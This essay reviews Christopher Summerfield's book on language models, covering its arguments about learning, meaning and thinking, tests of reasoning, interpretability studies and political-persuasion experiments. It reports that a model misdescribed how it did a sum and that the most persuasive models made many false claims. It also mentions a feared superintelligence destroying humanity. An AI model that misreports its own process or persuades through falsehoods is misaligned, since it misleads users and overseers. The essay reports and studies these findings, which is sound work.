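# Christopher Summerfield's These Strange New Minds: its arguments, the evidence for them and its reviews

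## The book, its author and its account of how machines learned language

*These Strange New Minds* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Oxford, is a book for general readers about language models. These are neural networks that have learned to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT and its rivals have had further training that makes them answer as assistants. Summerfield argues that these systems learned about the world from text alone and that what they do counts as thinking. By his "duck test", a system that behaves as if it thinks should get the benefit of the doubt. He sees the main dangers in assistants personalised to each user and in AI systems interacting with one another. Much of his argument depends on the claim that the systems learned about the world from text alone, which most computer scientists would have rejected a few years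 earlier and which puts him at odds with Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the last century.

Summerfield trained in London, New York and Paris, according to Science of the Times' *Christopher Summerfield*, and runs an Oxford laboratory that studies how people learn and make decisions. On the University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* page, he says he uses neural networks as theories of human learning and also studies them for their own sake. While a professor, he also worked at Google DeepMind until 2023. He became research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests new AI models, in January 2024, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026) still introduced him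 as its research director in April 2026.

Viking published the British hardback of Summerfield's book on 6 March 2025 and, according to Kirkus Reviews' *These Strange New Minds*, the American edition on 11 March. A Penguin paperback followed in 2026. In a June 2025 interview, Metacast's *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025), Summerfield said he had finished the book at the end of 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The phrase "all of us alive in 2024" in the introduction suggests some light revision after that, but the newest models he discusses there are GPT-4 and the first Gemini. According to Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think* (2026), he notes in a later afterword that models already reason and converse more effectively.

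Summerfield divides the book into six parts. The first two cover the history of AI and how language models work. In parts three and four he asks whether the models think and what they should say, and in parts five and six he asks what they could do and whether they will destroy humanity.

### Chess and ice skating

Summerfield tells the history as a contest between two old views of knowledge. Rationalists hold that knowledge comes mainly from reasoning with built-in structure, while empiricists hold that it comes mainly from experience. He compares the rationalist view to chess, whose rules fit on a page and in principle let anyone work out the rest by thinking hard. He compares the empiricist view to ice skating, which no rulebook can teach because the ice is full of ruts and slippery patches, so the skater has to practise.

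The rationalists had the first go at building a mind. In the seventeenth century Gottfried Leibniz imagined a logical language whose symbols a machine could manipulate to find out what is true, and in the nineteenth George Boole reduced much of reasoning to combinations of AND, OR and NOT. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and found at least one proof neater than theirs. Summerfield likes to call it the first superintelligence. (In the Metacast interview he dates both it and Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* to 1958. The book has 1956 for the theorem prover, and Chomsky published in 1957.)

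Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current state of a problem with the desired state and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. It could work out how to ferry foxes and chickens across a river without letting the foxes outnumber the chickens, and on one puzzle of this sort it went through fifty-seven subgoals. It never got far beyond puzzles because, in Summerfield's account, the world is full of odd exceptions that logic handles badly. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but no general intelligence followed, and opinion swung towards learning. Summerfield contrasts Marvin Minsky's remark from the 1960s that, given the right descriptions, "learning isn't really important" with the claim by Ilya Sutskever, who led the development of ChatGPT, that with lots of data and a big neural network "success is the only possible outcome".

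Research on language went through the same cycle. In 1957 Chomsky set out to find the rules that generate all the valid sentences of a language. Early programs tried to apply such rules, and statistical methods challenged this approach. By 2015 a neural network trained on Shakespeare could produce lines that looked like Shakespeare but made no sense. Summerfield did not believe then that more data would solve the problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users within eight weeks.

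It is a good story but a little too neat, because neural networks also disappointed people for decades. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who reviewed the book in the TLS (2025), attributes their success after 2010 to the text and images on the web, parallel computing chips and better training methods, and later to the transformer, a network design from 2017 that suits sequences such as sentences. Data and hardware did more to settle the debate than any new argument for empiricism. Summerfield doesn't declare either side the clear winner. He told Metacast that the rationalists were right about the importance of reasoning but wrong about how a system acquires it. Developers now reward models for reasoning step by step, a method he discussed on the unSILOed Podcast, so reasoning is central to AI again, as something a network learns.

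### Training a language model

In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Then it gets the word that actually came. The penalty for a poor guess is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word *w* in its context:

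surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | the words before it)

Suppose the text runs "the plumber sent me a" and the next word is "bill". If the network gave "bill" one chance in eight, the surprisal is 3 bits; at one chance in two, it would be 1 bit. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, so that the surprisal would have been slightly smaller. It repeats this over billions of words.

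Nobody tells the network what a noun is, but it has to pick up some grammar and geography to guess the next word well. It needs grammar to tell that "are" is a better guess than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", and geography to complete "the capital of Peru is". Summerfield goes further and argues that human learning is itself essentially predictive, an argument the Publishers Weekly reviewer calls provocative.

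After this stage, a network continues whatever text it is given, and often follows a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until it produces answers that the second network scores highly. Brian Christian, who did his doctorate under Summerfield, describes the method on the University of Oxford's *Brian Christian* page as a promising but incomplete way to capture human norms and preferences. A chatbot trained this way learns from people's judgments as well as from text, which slightly qualifies the phrase "from text alone", but it still learns without sight or hearing.

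### Meaning from neighbouring words

Summerfield uses distributional semantics, the theory that one can derive a word's meaning from the words that occur near it, to explain how guessing words can teach a machine about meaning. As a toy example with invented counts, suppose someone counts how often three words occur near "beak" and near "invoice" in a small pile of texts.

| Word | Near "beak" | Near "invoice" | Cosine with "duck" |
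|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| swan | 6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| plumber | 1 | 6 | 0.16 |

Each pair of counts can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and words that appear in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar their directions are. It is the sum of the products of the matching counts, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For duck and swan that is (8 × 6 + 0 × 1) / (8 × √37), or 48 / 48.7, which is 0.99. For duck and plumber it is 8 / 48.7, or 0.16. The method therefore places duck closer to swan than to plumber, and the person counting doesn't need to know what any of the words mean.

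Mitchell's example in the TLS is "bill", which can belong to a bird or to a tradesman. If its counts are 5 and 5, its cosine is 0.71 with duck and 0.81 with plumber, which gives little indication of which meaning is intended. Adding the arrow of a nearby word moves bill's arrow towards one meaning or the other. If "duck" is nearby in the sentence, the sum is (13, 5), which has a cosine of 0.93 with duck and 0.51 with plumber. If "plumber" is nearby, the sum is (6, 11) and the cosines are 0.48 and 0.94.

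A real model uses thousands of dimensions, which it learns by predicting words rather than from a table of counts. It also learns how much weight to give each neighbour and how word order matters. Simple addition ignores word order, so "dog", "bites" and "man" add up to the same arrow whether the dog or the man does the biting. This weakness with structure was long the standard objection to distributional theories. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, regard language models as a success for the distributional tradition because the models overcame this weakness.

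### Two routes to meaning

The arrows still connect words only with other words. They seem to lack grounding, the link between words and what they stand for that the senses or action supply. Summerfield had expected this lack to be fatal, because he thought nobody could know what a cat is from reading about cats. He told Metacast that he was wrong, and that this is perhaps the most astonishing scientific discovery of the century.

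Summerfield distinguishes two roads to meaning in a passage that Mitchell quotes in the TLS. A learner finds that "spider" goes with "web" on the "high road of linguistic data", and sees a spider in the middle of its web on the "low road of perceptual data". Most people take both roads. A model trained only on text has just the high road, and Summerfield concludes that any thinking it does must be very different from ours.

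He still claims that each of the major models knows vastly more than any living person, and that they learned it without "the tiniest peek" at the natural world. The second claim is too broad, because Google trained Gemini, one of the models he names, on images and sound as well as text. He acknowledges on the unSILOed Podcast that models now have such data. GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model of 2020, is a better example.

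The evidence in the opening chapters comes from conversations with a model. Summerfield asked GPT-4 whether sunflowers grow on the moon, and it replied that nothing lives there because the moon lacks an atmosphere, water and stable temperatures. Few people can have written about sunflowers on the moon, so the model probably put the answer together from more general facts. That is some evidence, but an answer in words tests only the high road. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), the psychologists Lake and Murphy judged that the models of the day matched human ratings of word similarity fairly well but fell short in many other respects because they were too closely tied to text. Models have improved enormously since, but answering a question about cats well is still different from recognising a cat.

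A less mysterious reading of the result is that the people who wrote the text could see, and their sentences preserve much of the order they saw, which gives the model second-hand grounding. Summerfield comes close to this view when he compares what a model gets to hearsay and says that huge volumes of language contain enough structure to support surprisingly accurate inferences about the world.

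### The dispute with Chomsky

Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, mental structure specific to language. His best-known argument is that the speech children hear is too limited to determine the rules of syntax, yet they all acquire those rules, so some of the structure must be innate. According to Mitchell's summary in the TLS, language models are a "fatal counterexample" to this theory because they learned language from data, with no engineered structure specific to language. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) makes much the same case at length.

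Summerfield's 2025 statement is much milder. He told Metacast that Chomsky was right that language has rules but wrong about how learners acquire them. He accepts that people have an inborn predisposition for language, because chimpanzees and gorillas cannot learn structured syntax, although they scheme politically. But he thinks calling something inborn only raises the question of how it got there.

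The obvious problem with the counterexample is that GPT-3 learned from far more text than a child hears. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 200 billion words. BabyLM, a contest in training models on child-sized data, set an upper limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. GPT-3 had about two thousand times as much, and a child listening at the usual rate would need nearly 30,000 years to hear it all. Summerfield makes a similar comparison in the book, with a listener who starts in the last ice age.

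But he thinks the comparison is false. A model carries what it learns in one round of training into the next, whereas his children do not inherit his memories. They inherit a brain that evolution shaped over very many generations, which did part of the learning for them. Counting the words a child hears leaves out this part, and nobody knows how to measure it in words.

This is a fair defence of the models' efficiency, but it weakens Summerfield's case against Chomsky. If evolution supplied part of what children need to learn language, then children do start with structure, which is half of what Chomsky claimed. And a model that needed two thousand childhoods' worth of text cannot refute the claim that one childhood's worth would not be enough. The remaining question is whether children inherit rules of grammar or more general habits of learning that happen to suit language. Small models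 are more useful than ChatGPT for studying this, and they are cheap to train. Futrell and Mahowald put the electricity for training one at home at about 36 cents.

### An experiment with impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model would learn a humanly impossible language just as readily as a human one. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They created a range of artificial languages by altering every sentence in the BabyLM texts according to a rule. The languages ranged from ones with words in random order to ones whose grammar was merely odd. In one of the odd languages, a marker for singular or plural comes four words after the verb, so in "He cleans his very messy books" it would follow "books".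 In the control version, the marker comes straight after the verb. Linguists commonly hold that no human language has a grammatical rule that depends on counting words like this.

For each language, the team trained a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from scratch five times, with a different random starting point each time. They then measured perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

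Unaltered English was the easiest to learn. Randomly shuffled text was the hardest, text shuffled by a fixed rule was somewhat easier, and text shuffled within groups of three tokens came close to English. The overall gap was very small for the counting languages, so the researchers looked at the marker alone. Throughout training, the models assigned the marker a higher probability in its natural place than four words later. They still learned to count, but less well. The researchers also swapped internal signals between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the network tracked number. The counting models used the same mechanism as the control model, but the control model acquired it sooner.

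This result refutes the claim that models learn anything equally well, at least for this one design and for languages derived from English. It is less clear what the models prefer. Kallini and colleagues suspect information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to stand close together. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the comparison did not include rules based on phrases, which matter most to Chomsky's school, since "straight after the verb" is also a rule about position. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), Kallini and Potts cite two follow-up studies that agree with the original finding and one with more mixed results. It is also uncertain whether people would pass the test. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, point to a 2003 study whose subjects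 learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

### What a working model can prove

Linguists disagree about what language models mean for their field. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that the models can inform the study of language but do not make linguistic theory unnecessary. Their article drew 25 commentaries. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks it unscientific to grade the models by their fit with one theory of grammar. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics". Outside that exchange, Ramchand (2025), who works in Chomsky's tradition, denies that they are a rival theory.

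The firmest result is that a system trained on strings of words can learn grammatical structure. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the simple statistical models of his day could not distinguish ungrammatical sentences from rare ones, and many linguists concluded that no system trained on strings of words could learn grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reply that children start from sounds, yet nobody infers that sounds are all they can represent. They cite two experiments on forming questions. To turn "the dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause, rather than "can", which comes first. In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained on such questions had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based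 on structure.

A learner without built-in grammar can acquire the kind of structure that universal grammar was supposed to explain, so anyone who said that no such learner could exist was mistaken. This doesn't show that a child is such a learner. Futrell and Mahowald say that the models are not an argument against innate biases, but are evidence against the idea that those biases must be specific to language and absolute. The networks may even succeed by learning the same structures that Chomsky's followers describe, which would strongly support the followers' account.

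Using a language model to explain how children learn language requires stating which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the child. Kallini and Potts call this a linking hypothesis and offer one about memory. Many current models have in effect perfect recall of long passages, unlike people, so weakening a model's memory should make it favour languages that keep related words close together, as human languages do. Experimenters can test this proposal, but it is far from explaining how a three-year-old learns to talk. Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, imagines aliens who learned our language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone should expect their minds to use human mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald would still want to study how the aliens' minds work.

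## Whether language models think: the argument and the tests

Aliens who had taught themselves English from our books would obviously have minds. Many people doubt that language models do, and Summerfield gives the third part of his book to the question. In a line that Mitchell quotes in the TLS, he concludes that they are "minds, of sorts", though unlike any we have met before. His argument has four steps:

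1. Nobody has an agreed definition of "thinking" or "understanding". Summerfield concedes this in the book, and in an interview, Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* (2025), he wondered what it would take to "understand" a combustion engine, or why the Second World War happened.
2. We apply these words to other people on the strength of what they say and do.
3. Language models now do much of the same. They solve problems in steps, and writing the steps out improves their answers, as it does ours.
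4. So to deny that they think at all, the book argues, takes "a new and rather convoluted definition" of thinking.

The fourth step is the problem, because sceptics can't be departing from an agreed definition of "thinking" if there isn't one. Some sceptical definitions are also quite simple, for example that thinking is what a conscious being does when it works something out.

The duck test turns this argument into a rule of thumb. If something swims and quacks like a duck, we should presume that it is one and stop "inventing abstruse arguments" to explain its behaviour some other way. Sceptics therefore bear the burden of proof. The test draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Summerfield told Metacast that this is broadly his own view. So he isn't troubled that models, in a phrase from the book that Reason quotes, "work by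 multiplying together large matrices of numbers" while brains run on electrical signals in living tissue.

But the duck test differs from functionalism. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would pass the duck test, though a functionalist could still deny that it thinks, because it only looks up replies, and functionalists also care about the internal steps that produce them.

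Summerfield's second argument is about those inner steps. He told Metacast that brains and artificial networks share computational principles, though they differ in detail. Brains have many kinds of synapse, and their circuits mostly loop back on themselves, unlike a transformer's. But recordings from monkeys and scans of people show patterns of activity whose geometry resembles that of the patterns inside artificial networks. He thinks the simplest explanation is that engineers have built something a bit like a brain, and it therefore does things a bit like a brain. The resemblance is suggestive, but two systems that work differently can share a geometry because both reflect the structure of what they represent. For example, a street map and a taxi driver's memory both put the station near the river.

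Summerfield told Metacast that saying a model reasons implies nothing about its moral standing or the relationships people should have with it. According to the hosts' summary of a podcast, Artificiality Institute's *Chris Summerfield* (2026), he also said that models lack the motivational systems that give people a consistent purpose. This makes them "exceptionally mercurial", so they go along with one prompt and then with another that contradicts it.

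### Equivalentists and exceptionalists

Summerfield divides the dispute into two camps. Equivalentists would say that a machine "thinks" or "believes" if it did what a thinking person does. Exceptionalists hold that human minds, and perhaps those of other living things, have something that machines lack, so it is always a mistake to use such words for a machine. He told Metacast that the two camps are a cartoon of the ends of a spectrum.

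Summerfield considers exceptionalism defensible but ideological, a radical humanism that reserves certain words for people. In the book he compares it, "somewhat cheekily" by his own account, with the resistance to Darwin and to the idea that the earth goes round the sun. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Darwin's opponents eventually lost on the evidence, whereas Summerfield complains that the exceptionalists' view doesn't depend on evidence.

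### The room and the library

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against anything like the duck test. He imagined an English speaker alone in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to produce answers good enough to convince Chinese speakers, though he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

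The usual reply is that the man is only one component. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, and the understanding may belong to the whole system. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that he contained the whole system, and still not know what the symbols meant. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* maintains that language models have fatally undermined the thought experiment. The models at least make the experiment harder to picture. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetical operations for each token, so a man doing one a second by hand would take about 11,000 years to produce a piece of a word. It seems obvious that a man with a book doesn't understand Chinese, but much less obvious what to say about a process of that size. Searle could still insist that size makes no difference.

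In lecture slides, the linguist Emily Bender (2025) reasons that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained to predict strings of text receives only the form. She thinks comparisons with children are misleading, since children learn to talk among other people. The India Forum (2025), in a critical review of a book she co-wrote, traces the phrase "stochastic parrots" to her in 2021. The phrase suggests that models repeat what they have learned without understanding it. "Stochastic" refers to chance, because a model picks its words by probability.

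One of Bender's thought experiments is set in the National Library of Thailand, a setting Summerfield borrows for a chapter title. In it, you know no Thai and can't read the script, but you may use every book in the building except those with pictures or writing in another language. You have unlimited time and nobody to talk to. Bender thinks you would learn which strings of characters tend to follow which, but never what any of them meant. The web developer Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, picked out her conclusion that a model's only knowledge is of the "distribution of linguistic form".

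The reader in the library is a poor stand-in for a language model, because no human could keep track of the patterns in millions of books. A network trained only on those books might well answer questions in Thai about Thai history. But it would have no link from Thai words to anything outside the library, so it couldn't pick out a mango in a bowl of fruit, even if it could give you a recipe for mango with sticky rice. Bender thinks meaning requires such a link, while Summerfield thinks it is one of two routes to meaning. Models that also learn from images have some links of this kind, so her objection is weaker against them than against GPT-3.

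Summerfield thinks people also learn by prediction, so he has a reply to critics who consider prediction too basic to produce thought. That reply doesn't address Bender's objection, which is about what the model has to predict.

### Eliza and Clever Hans

The duck test also depends on people being good at recognising thinking. In the 1960s a chatbot called Eliza imitated a psychotherapist with templates such as "Tell me more about X", where X was whatever the user had just mentioned. Many users felt that it understood them deeply. Mitchell asks in the TLS how far ChatGPT's users are making the same mistake, especially as nobody agrees on what real understanding would be.

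Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, also fooled people into thinking he could do arithmetic. He tapped out the answers with his hoof, stopping when he saw a signal that his trainer gave without realising it.

Summerfield accepts all this. He told Metacast that pet owners anthropomorphise constantly, and that two of the hundred most visited websites offer AI companions. But he treats a model's abilities as a separate matter, and said that models are "not just clever Hans". The Eliza effect may explain why a user believes that a chatbot is a friend, but not why the chatbot solves an equation correctly.

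This defence works well if somebody can check the answer, but it is weak when the only evidence is that the user feels understood. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioners by having people ask him questions they couldn't answer. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to give it a problem whose answer isn't in its training data.

### Mitchell's objections

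Mitchell accepts that the models have captured something of the semantics of language. Her main complaint is that Summerfield conflates the debate about whether any machine could think with the debate about whether today's language models do. A person can easily believe that a machine could think but that today's models don't, and Mitchell thinks Summerfield is unfair to treat such people as exceptionalists.

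She has a point. In the Metacast interview, which came out a month after her review, Summerfield said that some people who claim models aren't much good at reasoning are presenting an ideological stance as an empirical one. No doubt some are, but how well models reason is an empirical question, and people can get it wrong without being ideological.

Mitchell also finds the duck test too weak to justify calling models minds, and thinks Summerfield offers little else that is convincing. She suggests that his own account of how models differ from people could support the opposite conclusion, since ChatGPT arguably has no sense of self, no motivations, no memory of its own experiences, no feelings and no drive to survive. Summerfield could accept almost all of that list, and by 2026 he was saying himself that models have no interests of their own. Their remaining disagreement is about whether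 to use the word "mind" for something that can reason but doesn't want anything.

Mitchell offers "cultural technology" as an alternative to "mind", meaning a tool for storing and passing on human knowledge, such as a library or the internet. She points out how odd it would sound to credit the Library of Congress with understanding its books, or with more knowledge than anyone alive. That is true, but the library doesn't answer questions. Someone who wanted to know whether sunflowers grow on the moon would have to find a book on plants and a book on the moon and work out the answer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who did much to popularise the term, uses it more broadly. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and her colleagues compared AI models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with libraries. A market can produce a price that none of its traders knew beforehand, so a cultural technology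 in this broader sense can produce something new.

Summerfield told Nautilus that it is more useful to think of AI as a tool, and that people talking to a chatbot are using a technology company's service. This sounds much closer to Mitchell's view than the title These Strange New Minds does. Calling AI a tool may be compatible with calling it a mind, since a guide dog has a mind and also helps its owner get around.

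Mitchell thinks the words used to describe a model affect what people expect of it, including whether they think they can have a romance with it, and could also affect how courts and regulators treat it. She points out that a mind that reads a book and thinks about it doesn't infringe copyright, whereas a library that hosts pirated copies does. The words alone can't settle such cases, because a person who memorises a novel and publishes it from memory also infringes. But the choice of words influences whether a court or regulator looks first at what the model learned, as with a mind, or at what the company copied, as with a library.

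### Puzzles

Tests can help answer Mitchell's practical question of whether today's models reason, and they can rule out particular explanations of how a model gets its answers. They can't define "think", so an exceptionalist can still call any success simulated reasoning, and an equivalentist can still attribute any failure to a thinker's limited abilities.

The best-known test said to show failure comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The team distrusted standard mathematics tests because the questions might have been in the training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of one competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 edition.

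So the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was a river crossing much like the foxes and chickens of the 1950s. Another was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

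On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

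*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, attributed much of the collapse to output limits and faulty puzzles. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and at five tokens a move the list would take about 164,000 tokens, far more than the limit. Some of the river crossings were impossible, because a boat for three can't get six pairs across under the rules. The models could also write a short program that printed the moves. The comment ends with the question of whether such tests can distinguish "reasoning from typing". Its acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and its human author, Alex Lawsen, later called it a joke paper.

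Even if it was a joke, the paper is right about the longest puzzles. It doesn't explain the failures at ten disks, where the list of moves would take only about 5,000 tokens. The program proves little, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a system could repeat it without reasoning. The experiment shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. That counts against the third step of Summerfield's argument only if people are reliable at them, and most people would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

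### Inside the network

Block's machine shows why it is worth looking inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inner workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of units that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which units influenced which.

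In one experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that units for Texas became active and, together with units for the idea of a capital, led to "Austin", so the model did not simply recall the answer as a memorised phrase. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, the model wrote rhyming couplets, and units for possible last words of the second line were active before it began writing that line.

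The swap shows that the middle step affects the model's answer. A table of stored answers has no middle step to alter, so the result counts against both the parrot and Block's machine as descriptions of what happened here. It also gives some support to Summerfield's second argument, though it doesn't show that a brain takes the same intermediate step. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

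They also found a reason to be careful with the third step of Summerfield's argument. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. Asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. So a model may not take the steps it writes down. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, and Summerfield is fond of Nick Chater's *The Mind Is Flat*, which argues that we make up much of our inner lives.

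### A theorem

A much stronger case of a model finding something new came in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of three-part clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts for *n* variables, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. There are better methods, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case must still grow exponentially with *n*. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) announced that the time need not grow exponentially.

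Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the method. The *o*(*n*) in the title stands for a quantity whose ratio to *n* approaches zero as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, more than two hundred times what Apple's team allowed for a puzzle. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The page that hosts the paper lists how much of it humans understand as "some parts".

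Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, failed when nobody in the room knew the answer. Nobody knew the answer here either, and most experts believed that no such algorithm existed. "Parrot" is therefore the wrong word if it means something that can only repeat. The narrow version of "cultural technology" is also hard to defend, since the algorithm was not already written down anywhere. It was reasonable in 2025 to doubt that language models could carry through a long piece of original reasoning, but it no longer is.

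Searle could reply that the man in his room could have produced the same proof, symbol by symbol, without knowing what it was about. The proof is also not evidence that models have what Mitchell says they lack, such as feelings or a sense of self. And few people thought that the Logic Theorist had a mind when it improved on Russell and Whitehead in 1956. But the Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in logic, whereas language models can also discuss a divorce or plan a holiday. How much that breadth counts towards having a mind depends on what one means by a mind.

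### Consciousness

Summerfield doesn't extend the duck test to consciousness. He told Publishers Weekly in November 2024 that we will probably never know whether AI is sentient, and he told Nautilus that consciousness is "very much in the eye of the beholder". He can't experience another person's inner life, but he treats people as conscious because of how they behave, as owners do with their pets. The philosopher Tom McClelland told Thought Economics that we normally judge whether something is conscious by watching what it does, and that language models have made that method unreliable.

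Summerfield seems to be a functionalist about thinking but an agnostic about experience. This is odd, because if a mental state is defined by what it does, then pain ought to be open to investigation in the same way as reasoning. The combination is respectable, but it needs its own argument.

He also expects people to treat humanlike AI as if it were sentient, and concludes that whether it is sentient won't matter. That follows only if all that matters is how people behave towards it. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies that young could not feel pain. The doctors acted on that belief, but it still mattered a great deal that they were wrong.

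## The risks: experiments with people and systems in use

According to Nautilus, Summerfield argues in the book that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity but may well make existing problems worse. In a June 2025 interview for the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, transcribed by Metacast, he said that the closing chapters set out three worries, which he still had a year and a half after finishing the book. The first is agents, AI systems that take actions for a user as well as supplying text. The second is personalisation, which fits a model's answers to one user's beliefs and preferences. The third is what will happen when many such systems interact.

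Mitchell's review in the TLS describes three camps that Summerfield sets against each other. Some AI safety researchers fear a catastrophe, for example that a superintelligent system told to fix global warming would destroy us as part of its solution. Effective accelerationists think the benefits of AI will be so great that governments should do nothing to slow it down. The people he calls "#AIhypers" think that progress is oversold, and that everyone should pay more attention to the harm AI already does. (The name is confusing, since they are the ones complaining about the hype.)

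Summerfield doesn't fit neatly into any of them. When Publishers Weekly asked him in 2024 what troubled him most, he began with intimate image abuse and financial fraud, the kind of present harms the "#AIhypers" stress. But he thinks the models are very capable, and over the long term he was more concerned about many systems interacting than about one running out of control.

### Autopropaganda

Autopropaganda is propaganda for the views a person already holds. Summerfield told Nautilus that social media feeds supply it. A personalised assistant could do the same by telling users only what they want to hear. He thinks the effect might be much stronger because the assistant could also argue with them.

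Summerfield helped to run the largest experiment on how well language models persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models, from some that could run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The model tried to persuade the participant to accept an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

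To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained some models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation made little difference compared with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
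| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a second network trained to predict persuasion (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and those claims were more often false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods probably weren't what changed people's minds, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every advantage they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. They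 also suggested that AI might come to outdo even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported this as its main result a year later.

So personalisation is a weak way to convert someone to a position that somebody else has chosen. But autopropaganda doesn't depend on converting anyone, and the experiment didn't test whether a model that agrees with its users hardens their views. The experiment does support Summerfield's point about dialogue. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

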